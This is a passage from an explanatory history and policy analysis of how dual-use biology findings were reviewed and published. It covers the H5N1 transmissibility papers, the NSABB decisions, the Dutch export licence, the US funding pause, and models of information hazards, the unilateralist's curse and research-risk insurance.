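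The Congressional Research Service thought enough federal money might overcome these difficulties, since the government already vetted people who handled select agents. But nobody had paid to build such a system before it was needed. Redaction would have protected only the details anyway, because Fouchier had already announced the main result in Malta.

### The second vote

In February 2012 a small group of flu and public health experts convened by WHO recommended publishing both papers in full. The authors revised their manuscripts, and NSABB met again in Bethesda, Maryland, on 29 and 30 March. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that officials handed members the drafts in the room because a foreign government considered one of them too dangerous to post or email.

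This time the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12–6 to publish Fouchier's after further revision. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasoning on each side. The majority thought the revised papers would not enable anyone to cause harm in the near term, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. They also thought the data might help health officials watch for dangerous strains, and that withholding them would hurt international cooperation. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper could be misused directly. They doubted that existing surveillance could catch such a virus in time, or that wild viruses would evolve the same way as the laboratory ones.

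The vote is weak evidence that the board had overestimated the danger in December. Members had received new information, including a classified briefing, but they had also lost their preferred option, which was to share the full results only with approved readers. They now had to choose between releasing the results to everyone or to no one. The board still considered both papers dual-use research of concern, and both the majority and the minority called for a way to share sensitive results selectively.

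At the meeting, Francis Collins, the director of NIH, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had funded the work, argued for publication. Ehrlich later proposed replacing NSABB with an independent commission, where agencies would have only a limited role in discussing studies they had funded.

Kawaoka's paper came out that spring and Fouchier's in June. Both researchers had waited months, but at the same time, and both still published in the journals they had chosen. They probably lost little credit, and the dispute made their papers far better known than most virology papers.

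### The Dutch export licence

Fouchier also needed permission from his own government. Many Dutch officials wanted to block publication outright but had no law that let them, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). They turned to European Union export controls, which are meant to stop the spread of weapons. These controls cover applied research but exempt fundamental research. In the officials' view, Fouchier needed an export licence to publish his methods in an American journal. If he published without one, he risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000.

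Fouchier at first refused to apply for the licence, then did so under protest. CIDRAP's *Dutch officials approve publication of Fouchier's H5N1 study* (2012) reported on 27 April that the government had granted it. His employer, Erasmus, then went to court to challenge the licence requirement. In September 2013 a district court sided with the government, and CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* noted that similar studies in the Netherlands would also need a permit.

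An appeal court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only on procedural grounds. The judges reasoned that Erasmus already had its licence, so it had no grounds for complaint and the lower court should never have heard the case. They did not decide whether the government had been entitled to demand a licence.

Koos van der Bruggen, a political scientist who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed the licence requirement still applied. A scientist who objected would have to go to court before asking for a licence. Few would do so, because the Erasmus case had taken about three years, and a scientist who wanted a ruling on the principle might have to leave a finished paper unpublished for as long while rivals kept working. Scientists who complied could publish within months, though they lost the chance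 to challenge the rule.

The courts also did not decide whether Fouchier's work counted as fundamental research, or whether the rule covered a Dutch journal that foreigners could read online. Fouchier said his work was fundamental research, though at other times he described it as a way to prevent bird flu or develop vaccines. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, still found the legal basis unclear. The academy had proposed a permanent committee that scientists could consult when unsure, but the government decided in October 2014 that its existing offices had enough expertise.

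### The botulinum paper of 2013

One journal did redact a paper on another subject. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* received a report of a new botulinum toxin that seemed to resist the antisera then available to treat botulism. Someone with the toxin's sequence could have made the toxin using standard techniques. The journal published the paper without the sequence, which it promised to keep confidential until there was an antidote.

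The researchers still got their publication and credit for the discovery, so the burden fell mostly on other scientists. Imperiale and Casadevall (2018), in *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation*, point out that without the sequence other researchers could not verify the finding or begin to develop countermeasures. The journal had promised to withhold the sequence until there was an antidote, but later work showed that antisera already available to doctors neutralised the toxin.

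Imperiale and Casadevall, two microbiologists who had served on NSABB for nine years, still call the decision responsible given what the editors knew. If the first report had been right, early publication could have exposed the public to a toxin with no treatment, but the secrecy would also have slowed the search for one. A few trusted laboratories with early access to the sequence might have settled the question sooner. NSABB had asked for this kind of managed access the year before.

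NSDD-189 did not prevent this redaction, because the authors and the journal arranged it themselves. However, the journal had to decide largely on its own. Imperiale and Casadevall had argued for a national board to advise editors in such cases, but none existed by 2018. They also noted that biologists could now post papers on preprint servers before any review, so an author could bypass a cautious editor.

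### The moratorium and the funding pause

Meanwhile, flu researchers had tried stopping the experiments as well. In January 2012 a group of about 40, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a pause in work to make H5N1 more transmissible. *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity* gives its planned length as 60 days, but it lasted about a year. US agencies that funded or carried out such work also observed it. As in the genetics pause of 1974, the leading competitors stopped together.

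The government, rather than the researchers, imposed the next halt. In the summer of 2014 dozens of CDC employees were potentially exposed to anthrax, six forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in an NIH storage room, and news broke that CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus. None of these incidents involved gain-of-function experiments, but they made officials less confident that laboratories could contain the results of such work. In October the White House stopped new federal funding for studies likely to make certain viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible between them through the air. The halt covered influenza viruses and the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, both severe respiratory diseases.

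HHS's *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) explained that work under government contracts had to stop, while scientists with grants were asked to pause voluntarily. The head of a funding agency could exempt research that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. The government planned to finish its review in 12 months, but the pause lasted 38 months.

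NIH first identified 18 projects that the pause might affect. In its briefing on the pause, the Congressional Research Service compared these with the 1,008 grants that Fauci's institute alone had issued in the 2013 financial year, and concluded that the effect was probably concentrated in a narrow field. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Collins later said that 21 projects were affected and that 10 of them, on flu or MERS, had received exceptions, which leaves 11 without one. When NIH lifted the pause in December 2017, officials still had not decided what to do with a handful of the suspended studies.

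### What the researchers said they lost

Scientists said the pause did much wider damage. KCUR's *Scientists Fight For Superbug Research As U.S. Pauses Funding* (2014) reported that they complained to NSABB five days after the announcement. Kanta Subbarao, a government virologist, wanted to adapt the MERS virus so it would make mice ill, because scientists had no small animal in which to test treatments. She said the pause would stop that work during an outbreak. Stacey Schultz-Cherry of St. Jude Children's Research Hospital said NIH had told her to stop projects that included surveillance of circulating flu viruses.

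Some of this harm may have been temporary. HHS announced in November that surveillance should continue unless it involved making viruses more dangerous, and several of the later exceptions covered MERS. But a laboratory could lose months while officials decided whether the pause applied to it. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois told Undark that NIH had held up his grant for a few months, although he worked with a low-risk flu strain. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins had to stop all his laboratory work on seasonal flu and suspected that reviewers had misunderstood the research.

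Officials counted projects, so their figures do not show how many technicians or young researchers lost work or changed fields. The Congressional Research Service listed researchers leaving and research moving to less strict countries as possible effects. Imperiale and Casadevall cite survey evidence that scientists in training may avoid the area, but this does not show that they did. Anice Lowen, a virologist at Emory University, told Undark that changing expectations are especially hard on trainees, who may be two or three years into a project before they learn they might not be able to publish it.

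Her colleague Seema Lakdawala cut back her work with dangerous pathogens when she opened her own laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later, the university's safety officers brought police to confiscate a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses, which they believed were select agents. The FBI called her, and she hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed proper procedures. She now avoids some experiments she thinks could matter for public health. Her case fell under the select-agent rules rather than the funding pause, but she blames the general atmosphere of suspicion for both.

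The effect on vaccines is harder to establish. Kawaoka predicted in 2014 that repeated pauses would slow improvements in vaccines and antiviral drugs. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy, then assessed the risks and benefits of gain-of-function research for the government. According to the minutes of NSABB (2016), it concluded that such studies were the only effective way to develop enough effective seasonal flu vaccine, and that they also informed decisions about pandemic strains. This supports the claim that a long, broad ban would do harm, but Gryphon estimated what the research could contribute and did not measure any delay from the pause.

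Thomas Inglesby, who directed a health security centre, objected that the assessment overstated the benefits because it mostly reflected the opinions of people who did the research. Gryphon's staff said they had interviewed only scientists who used both gain-of-function methods and alternatives, after few of those who used only alternatives responded.

Marc Lipsitch, a Harvard epidemiologist who had campaigned for a review, doubted that the paused flu studies would help surveillance. He argued in Scientific American that the effect of a genetic change depends on the rest of the virus, and that nobody had yet picked out a dangerous strain before it caused a pandemic. If he was right, the studies would have given health officials little warning even without the pause. Fouchier and Kawaoka disagreed with him about the risks and the benefits, and Kawaoka said his work had already shown that countries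 should keep stockpiles of bird flu vaccine.

Gryphon also found that publishing further flu studies would add little risk, because the methods were already public. Full publication in 2012 had therefore weakened the case for withholding later flu papers. Gryphon still saw a significant risk in publishing coronavirus studies. Inglesby replied that new experiments would create new hazards, whatever earlier papers had disclosed.

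### The new rules

Between 2012 and 2017, the US government introduced four sets of rules, each of which moved part of the review from the manuscript stage to an earlier one.

| Year | Who had to review | What they reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Federal funding agencies | Seven types of experiment with listed pathogens and toxins |
| 2013 | HHS | Proposals that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals (HHS later added another bird flu, H7N9) |
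| 2014 | Universities and other institutions with federal life-science money | Their own research of the types in the 2012 policy |
| 2017 | An HHS committee, before funding | Proposals likely to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens |

Under the 2012 policy, NIH checked 785 projects on the listed agents and designated ten, or 1.3%, as dual-use research of concern, seven of them on flu. For each designated project, the agency and the researcher agreed on a plan to reduce the risk, which could include changing the experiment or deciding in advance how to communicate the results. If the plan was not enough, the agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or stop funding it.

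The 2017 framework covered fewer projects but required closer review of them. It applied to work on pathogens that might cause a pandemic and that researchers had made more transmissible or more harmful. Imperiale told Undark that perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide did such work, a handful of them in the United States. CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* describes the framework's eight criteria for funding. They required, among other things, that the benefits justify the risks, that the laboratory be able to work safely, and that no equally effective but safer method be available.

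In an earlier draft of its advice, NSABB had said that funders should expect the results to be shared broadly. Under the final framework, researchers were asked only to communicate them responsibly. Michael Osterholm, a former member of the board, complained that the framework still did not specify which findings should be public, which should go only to people who needed them and which should be classified. Five years after the bird flu papers, the government still had no system for sharing restricted findings with approved readers.

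Others found the rules too narrow. Lipsitch thought the test for safer alternatives would rule out almost no experiments, because only a dangerous experiment can show whether a particular strain could easily become transmissible. Inglesby praised the framework's review before funding but objected that it exempted surveillance work. The Congressional Research Service doubted that the 2012 policy would have covered the Australian mousepox study, because the policy's list left out many pathogens. None of the four sets of rules covered private laboratories without federal money.

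Imperiale and Casadevall argued that strict controls could hold back work on the few listed agents while scientists overlooked other threats, such as Zika. They also thought that few scientists or editors could judge whether a result could be "reasonably anticipated" to cause harm, as the definition of dual-use research of concern required. A National Academies committee partly agreed in 2017, finding that the rules missed some emerging fields, such as genome editing, while possibly restricting research on select agents and pandemic pathogens more than security required.

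The committee also found that intervening early in a project is more appropriate than intervening at publication, and likely to be more effective. It based this finding on expert testimony and its own deliberations, and did not compare the results of early and late reviews. The bird flu dispute is a good example of what can go wrong with late review, because by the time NSABB saw the manuscripts, the experiments were complete and Fouchier had described them in public.

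Fouchier's result, like the mousepox one, was a surprise. His proposal had passed Dutch and American checks years before, and van der Bruggen says the team did not expect to succeed. Van der Bruggen recommended reassessing the risks as the work went on.

A slow early review can also end a project without anyone deciding that it is too dangerous. In February 2022 a team applied to NIH to study why certain mutations helped the Covid virus spread, using a weakened version of the virus. Reviewers judged the proposal worth funding but sent it to the HHS committee that the 2017 framework had set up. One of the scientists told Undark anonymously that the team had spent hundreds of hours preparing documents without a template. HHS did not comment on the details. The committee rejected the proposal in July 2024, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

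## Theories of hazardous information and shared cost, 2011–2022

The committees in the bird flu dispute had no settled way to judge how dangerous a paper was or to decide who should make the final decision on it. Between 2011 and 2022, a small number of philosophers and policy researchers, many of them at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked on both problems in general terms. Some also asked how to make the people who create a risk pay for it.

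### What makes information dangerous

Bostrom, who founded the institute, sorted information hazards by how the information travels and by the harm it does. Research papers mostly carry data and ideas or draw attention to them, but Bostrom described other channels. People can copy a template, such as the way a successful laboratory organises its work, even if nobody has written it down. An action can also signal something about the person who takes it. For example, if a subject attracts cranks, able scientists may avoid it to protect their reputations, and society loses the research they would have done.

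Among the harmful effects in Bostrom's typology, three matter most for research papers:

- An enemy hazard exists when information could strengthen an actual or potential enemy.
- A competitiveness hazard exists when it could strengthen a rival, who need not mean any harm. A laboratory that shows a half-finished method to a competitor runs this risk.
- A development hazard exists when progress in a field gives people capabilities that could do damage whoever holds them.

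The genome of the 1918 flu virus is a data hazard because of its form and a development hazard because of its effect. Companies spend heavily on patents, non-disclosure agreements and physical security to guard against competitiveness hazards because they would bear the loss themselves. Nobody has the same private reason to guard against a development hazard, since most of the loss would fall on other people.

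Bostrom also argued that even a country that cares only about its own security might have reason to slow its research. If it is far ahead in weapons but cannot keep its secrets for more than about one generation of technology, inventing faster brings both sides more destructive weapons sooner without widening its lead.

Bostrom thought the best response to an information hazard is often to ignore it, because ignorance has dangers of its own and society may already invest too little in knowledge. Restrictions on information have also often served special interests. But scholars tend to overrate their own fields, so outsiders might need a say in which research to promote. Bostrom's typology can help an editor notice a risk but not weigh it, because he did not try to estimate how common or serious each hazard is.

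Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argued in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the danger of a fact depends on who might use it, what else those people would need, and when. They considered weighing openness against secrecy the wrong way to frame the choice because it treats each fact as if its danger were fixed.

A rogue state might turn a finding into a weapon that a lone terrorist could not build from the same paper. If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated groups, they will probably discover an easy result themselves, so they would learn little from its publication, which may help defenders. If the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing the same result may give most of them something they could not have discovered alone.

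A dangerous project usually requires several pieces of knowledge. A new piece is more hazardous when few others are still missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous. That piece may be a practical skill that scientists seldom write down. A virus genome becomes more dangerous after publication as the equipment for building viruses from their sequences gets cheaper, and by then nobody can withdraw it.

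Both openness and secrecy can backfire. Lewis and colleagues cite historical work suggesting that the Geneva Protocol's ban on germ warfare persuaded Japan that Western powers thought such weapons useful, and that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start a bioweapons programme. Secrecy can leave well-meaning people unaware of a danger. The Australian government favoured publishing the mousepox result partly because another group might otherwise add the same gene to a contagious virus without realising the danger.

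Lewis and colleagues compared worst cases to decide how strong the argument for publishing had to be. For the supposed new botulinum toxin of 2013, the worst case was a new terrorist weapon that even skilled people would have found hard to make and spread. They thought this favoured at least limited disclosure. For mousepox, the worst case was a vaccine-resistant smallpox that might threaten civilisation, so the argument for publishing had to be much stronger. In the bird flu case, they considered natural threats as well as deliberate ones, since withholding the mutations might help a natural virus spread unnoticed.

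They recommended looking for such hazards before an experiment begins and then releasing information in whatever way gives attackers the least advantage over defenders. Authors might check who is asking for the details, or avoid pointing out how someone could misuse a result. The advice is sensible, but it relies on guesses about unidentified attackers. The judgement on botulinum was also made with hindsight, because by 2018 scientists knew that existing antitoxins worked.

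Scientists' incentives work against this advice. Funders increasingly require them to share their data, and Lewis and colleagues note that universities seldom grant tenure for papers a scientist chose not to publish. Restraint can occasionally benefit a discoverer, though, because a team that alone holds a sequence can keep working on it while rivals wait. Paul Keim, a microbiologist who commented on the botulinum case, called it unethical to impede competitors for personal, professional or commercial reasons.

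### When publication helps defenders

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks the comparison between attackers and defenders into a list of variables. An attacker gains little from a paper if they would have discovered its contents anyway or learned them from other attackers, if they cannot understand it, or if using it would require a lot of money and further knowledge. The people who gain most are skilled enough to apply the result but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone".

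The type of material released determines whom it helps. A scientific insight mainly helps capable people who could not quite have reached it alone. Computer code helps less capable people, since experts could rewrite it from the paper. A trained AI model helps anyone who could not afford to train one.

How much publication helps defenders depends on whether they already knew about the problem and how many of them will work on it afterwards. It depends most on whether an effective defence exists and how much it costs to put in place everywhere.

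Shevlane and Dafoe responded to AI researchers who had borrowed arguments for openness from computer security. Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders, because programmers can usually fix it within weeks and send the fix to users automatically. Fixes are harder to find or apply in other fields. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace master-keyed locks. Scientists still have no vaccine for some viruses. Nuclear engineering is a more extreme case, because a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge does not help anyone build a better bunker.

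AI often imitates people, so misuse tends to exploit ordinary social habits that programmers cannot patch. In Shevlane and Dafoe's example, criminals committed fraud by faking a chief executive's voice on the telephone. People recognise one another by voice, and giving up that habit would be disruptive. Software that detects fake voices might require surveillance of calls, and attackers could train their systems to evade detection. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication would harm security in a significant fraction of AI cases. But they considered only the effects on security, so a paper that would harm security might still be worth publishing for its scientific or economic benefits.

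Shevlane and Dafoe also rejected one of the most common arguments for publishing, that another group will soon publish the same thing. Rabi and Joliot both reasoned roughly this way in 1939. If every laboratory accepts the argument, they all publish, including those that would have preferred that no one did. Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. However, a laboratory that is alone in following this rule may lose credit for being first without keeping anything secret.

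### The unilateralist's curse

Even scientists who care only about the public good will publish too much if each decides alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) showed this in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* with a simple model adapted from auction theory. The winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the item's value, and so often pays too much. Similarly, the first scientist to publish a hazardous result tends to be the one who most underestimated the harm.

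Suppose that several scientists have the same result and that publishing it has a true value of −1 to society, so it would do more harm than good. Nobody knows the true value. Each scientist's estimate equals the true value plus an independent random error, which follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each publishes if their own estimate is above zero. A scientist makes this mistake only if the error is greater than 1, and the probability of that is

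p = 1 − Φ(1) ≈ 0.16,

where Φ(1) is the probability that the error is below 1. If there are N scientists, they all hold back with probability (1 − p)^N, so the probability that at least one publishes is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

In the model, a lone scientist has a 16% chance of publishing. With five scientists, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. None of the scientists is selfish or leans towards optimism on average.

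A veto has the opposite effect. If publication requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, as with the wartime secrecy orders. The table applies the same assumptions to five scientists under four rules. The useful result has a true value of +1.

| Rule | Chance of publishing the harmful result | Chance of publishing the useful result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | more than 99.9% |
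| One chosen member decides | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Anyone may veto | about 0.01% | 42% |

These figures depend on the errors being independent. Scientists who trained together and read the same papers probably make similar mistakes, which weakens the curse but also makes a vote less reliable. If they all made the same error, the chance of publishing the harmful result would be 16% under every rule.

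Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity," under which people in this situation should reduce their willingness to act alone by just enough to cancel the curse. They described three ways to do this.

The scientists can pool their evidence and discuss it, but they may not know who else has the result, and they may be trying to avoid telling others. People also go on disagreeing after long discussion, as the vote on Fouchier's paper showed.

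A scientist who can't consult anyone can correct for the curse privately by asking what the result is probably worth if everyone else has looked at it and decided against publishing. Suppose that the true values of results in a field vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A scientist working alone should then publish whenever the estimate is above zero. Each of two scientists should require an estimate above 0.54, and each of four an estimate above 1. With four scientists, the higher threshold lowers the chance that someone publishes the harmful result from 50% to 9%, and the chance that someone publishes the useful one from almost 100% to 94%. Few people could do this calculation for a real paper, because they wouldn't know how many rivals they had or how large the errors in the estimates tended to be.

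Scientists can also keep their own opinion but let the group decide. They might follow a law or custom, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think a vote would go. Bostrom and colleagues cite the 1974 genetics pause as an example of scientists agreeing to wait for a joint decision.

It is less clear who should vote. If only people able to publish the result can vote, those who gave up that line of work because it seemed too dangerous are excluded, and the remaining voters would be more favourable to publication. Including everyone the result might affect would be fairer but hard to organise, especially if they must not learn the details.

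Critics can object that deferring to a group may suppress useful warnings. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971 and revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going. Most people with access to those documents presumably opposed releasing them, so a vote would have kept them secret. A virologist who finds a dangerous weakness in a vaccine could face the same opposition from colleagues. Deference can also prevent caution. Szilard was the only member of the Columbia group who wanted secrecy in 1939, so a vote would have gone against him.

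Bostrom and colleagues suggest in reply that people may remember successful rebels better than harmful ones, and that a wider electorate might have supported Ellsberg. Even if acting alone has done more good than harm so far, the curse may have helped only because past scholars were too obedient. They think this obedience has weakened because science now rewards originality and priority. The argument is plausible, but they offer no evidence of how strong either obedience or the curse is in any modern field. Their principle therefore suits a group with no strong habit of silence better than an agency whose staff already fear speaking out.

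### Caution among competitors

Competing companies also have to consider what caution will cost them. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield analysed responsible AI development as a collective action problem, in which all companies would be better off if all were careful but each may gain by taking less care. Customers, courts and regulators give a company some reason to make its systems safe, but if being first to market is valuable enough, it may still spend less on safety than it would without rivals.

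They identified five conditions that make a developer more likely to accept the cost of caution:

- It trusts that the others will be careful too.
- It expects a large benefit if everyone is careful.
- It would lose little if it were careful and the others were not.
- It would gain little by rushing while the others were careful.
- It expects to suffer if everyone rushes.

An example with invented payoffs shows how these conditions interact. Two companies each receive 10 if both are careful and 4 if both rush. If only one rushes, it receives 7 and the careful one receives 0. A company that thinks its rival will be careful with probability q expects 10q from caution and 7q + 4(1 − q) from rushing. Caution has the higher expected payoff if q is above 4/7, or about 57%. If an outside fund guaranteed 2 to a company that was careful alone, this threshold would fall to 40%. But if the lone rusher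 received 12 instead of 7, rushing would have the higher expected payoff whatever the value of q.

Joliot's team may have faced the same problem in 1939, because a promise from the Americans would not have compensated the team for any credit or money it lost if someone broke the pact.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield suggested correcting companies' false beliefs about their rivals, working together on shared safety problems, opening development to outside scrutiny and rewarding high standards. Askell and Brundage worked at OpenAI, so they knew the competitive pressures well but also had an interest in solutions that companies could lead. Their paper argues for these steps but does not measure how much any company would give up. Companies also weigh the public's benefit only when customers, courts or regulators give them reason to. One way to change this is to charge companies for the risk they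 create.

### Insurance against harm

In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed that experts convert the risk of dangerous biology research into money and add it to the cost of the grant. They started from Gryphon Scientific's assessment of the bird flu experiments, which had put numbers on the risk of accidents but described the benefits only in words. With the risk priced, scientists reviewing a proposal could compare its merit with its full cost to society, as they already compare it with the cost of salaries and equipment.

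At present most of that cost falls on other people. In 2007 foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site with poorly maintained drains at Pirbright, England. The authorities could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so nobody at the site paid damages. The government paid to slaughter animals, farmers lost business and shoppers paid higher prices. In notes on the insurance idea, Cotton-Barratt also observed that no natural mechanism makes researchers choose a safer method that would bring the same benefits.

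The insurance version of the proposal would make laboratories liable for accidents even without negligence and require them to buy insurance. Many universities now cover their own losses, but none could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of a lawsuit does little to deter them from risking losses greater than their assets. An insurer would have more money and would lose some of it if it underestimated the risk.

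The basic premium is the probability of an accident multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose that a laboratory has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an accident that would cost the public $5 billion. The premium is

0.0001 × $5 billion = $500,000 a year,

before the insurer's expenses and profit. If better equipment halved the risk, the laboratory would save $250,000 a year, so it would have a financial reason to buy anything that cost less than that.

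No insurer could pay for a pandemic, so Farquhar and colleagues accepted that the law might have to cap liability. With a cap of $1 billion, the premium in the example falls to $100,000, and the public bears the other $400,000 of expected damage without compensation. The United States has used a similar arrangement for nuclear power since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Operators must buy as much insurance as the market offers and jointly cover more than $10 billion beyond it. But they do not have to set that money aside, so the industry carries a large uninsured risk.

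Insurance works better for accidents than for publications. If a terrorist used a published method, a court would struggle to trace the attack to one paper, and vague liability might deter scientists from harmless work. For such cases, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a charge that a public body would set and collect in advance, based on an expert estimate of the risk. Nobody would have to prove who caused the harm. But laboratories and politicians might press the body to set a convenient figure, and it would lack an insurer's financial reason to resist them.

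Either scheme would raise the price of risky research. Farquhar and colleagues suggested increasing science budgets to compensate, because governments already pay for these risks through disaster relief. They also suggested forbidding insurers from raising premiums after an accident, because increases would tempt laboratories to hide mistakes. If research moved to countries without the rule, leading journals could demand proof of insurance before publishing.

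Szilard's fund would have compensated physicists for withholding their results, whereas this proposal would charge laboratories for the danger they create. It would not repay a careful scientist for lost credit, but it could help indirectly by charging more to rivals who took greater risks.

### The disputed price of a pandemic

An accurate premium requires a reliable estimate of the probability of an accident, and experts on the bird flu experiments disagreed enormously about that probability. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, started from American reports of infections among laboratory staff, which included four in high-containment (BSL-3) laboratories between 2004 and 2010. Four infections over 2,044 recorded laboratory-years gave a yearly risk of about 0.2% per laboratory. They combined this with a chance of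 roughly 5% to 60% that an infected worker would start a wider outbreak.

In *Gain-of-Function Research*, Selgelid (2016) cites an estimate that each year of such research in one laboratory carries a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic, which would kill 2 million to 1.4 billion people. Multiplying the high figures gives 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. Multiplying the low figures gives 200, although the summary that Selgelid quotes gives 2,000.

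Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, used the same American data and reached a very different answer for the laboratory in Rotterdam. None of the reported infections involved a virus, so Fouchier began with a risk below 1 in 70,000 for each worker each year, and then reduced it for each safeguard:

- Airtight cabinets, protective clothing and training made infection 10 times less likely.
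- Vaccination prevented 65% of the remaining infections.
- Antiviral drugs after any suspected exposure prevented 80% of those that were left.

Fouchier estimated that among ten workers there would be less than one infection in a million years. He then reduced the chance of onward spread 100-fold because vaccinated and treated workers would shed less virus, another 100-fold because of quarantine, and by half because the altered viruses spread less well than pandemic flu. His final estimate was less than one escape with onward spread every 33 billion years.

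Some of these reductions rest on clinical studies, but Fouchier acknowledged that nobody had measured the tenfold effect of the cabinets and training. Multiplying the reductions is also correct only if the safeguards fail independently. If a worker did not notice an exposure, the drugs and the quarantine, which together account for a 500-fold reduction, would both come too late. Fouchier thought an unnoticed exposure unlikely because the laboratory monitored its equipment electronically.

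In *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby objected that the absence of recorded viral infections does not show that the risk is near zero. With no infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, a standard rule puts the upper limit on the risk per laboratory-year at three divided by 2,044, or about 0.15%, only slightly below the 0.2% they had first used. They added that workers had caught viruses in or from high-containment laboratories in several other places, including Singapore, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, and that many infections go unreported.

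The next table converts the estimates into a yearly charge for one laboratory. It counts each death as a $1 million loss, a figure chosen only to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Estimate | Yearly chance | Charge if 2 million die | Charge if 1.4 billion die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, low | 0.01% | $200 million | $140 billion |
| Lipsitch and Inglesby, high | 0.1% | $2 billion | $1.4 trillion |
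| Fouchier | below 1 in 33 billion | below about $60 | below about $42,000 |

The charge would end the research on Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures but would be negligible for a laboratory on Fouchier's. A liability cap would settle their disagreement about deaths but not about probability. With a cap of $10 billion, the premium would be $1 million to $10 million a year on Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 30 cents a year on Fouchier's.

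Gryphon Scientific's estimate was much closer to the critics'. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, Gryphon put the yearly chance of a pandemic from an accident in this kind of research at 0.002% to 0.1% across all US laboratories. Even the low end is hundreds of thousands of times Fouchier's figure, though Gryphon's estimate covers many laboratories, some of them probably less careful than the one in Rotterdam. The high end is 50 times the low end, so an insurer that trusted the estimate would still struggle to set a premium. Gryphon also judged deliberate misuse to be about as serious a risk as accidents, and liability insurance would largely not cover misuse.

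### Self-interest on both sides

Fouchier's own research depended on the answer, which is a reason to have someone else check the calculation, though it does not make the calculation wrong. Evans and colleagues make a similar point about decisions to publish. They expect some seriously dangerous papers to be published under voluntary self-regulation, because scientists' careers and publishers' profits depend on publication and neither group is usually well placed to judge a security threat.

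Adding career rewards to the model makes the unilateralist's curse worse. Suppose each of the five scientists in the earlier example values the credit for publishing at 0.5, and so publishes whenever their estimate is above −0.5. The chance that at least one of them publishes the harmful result then rises from 58% to 84%.

Evans and colleagues expect regulators to have the opposite bias, exaggerating a paper's harms and undervaluing its benefits. The public will blame regulators if someone misuses a paper they allowed, but nobody will thank them if one leads to a cure years later. Scientists who cannot predict what a regulator will forbid may also avoid harmless projects that look risky.

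They propose several safeguards borrowed from the theory of free speech. One is that the body that restricts research should be independent of elected politicians and of the agencies that fund the research. NSABB did not meet this standard, because NIH coordinated the board, funded the bird flu work, and dismissed the board's original members in 2014.

Stricter controls should also need stronger justification. American courts strike down a law that restricts speech because of its content unless the law serves a compelling interest, is narrowly tailored, and restricts speech as little as possible. Evans and colleagues would apply a similar test to the most intrusive limits on research. Withholding the botulinum sequence until there was an antidote would be easier to defend than a permanent ban, because the delay restricted the timing of publication more than its content.

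Their third safeguard limits which dangers a regulator may cite to justify a restriction. It comes from the philosopher Thomas Scanlon, who asked what restrictions free and equal citizens could reasonably refuse. They could accept a ban on bomb-making instructions, because it leaves them free to form their own opinions, but could refuse a ban on revolutionary arguments, because it treats them as unfit to judge what they hear. By this test, a government could restrict a method for making a pandemic virus but could not suppress climate data because the data were politically awkward.

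These safeguards would make abuse harder, but somebody would still have to judge whether a particular paper was dangerous enough. Honest experts could disagree widely, as the estimates for the bird flu work show. Evans and colleagues also concede that censorship is difficult when anyone can post a paper online, but they argue that even an imperfect restriction may be worthwhile if the alternative could kill billions of people.

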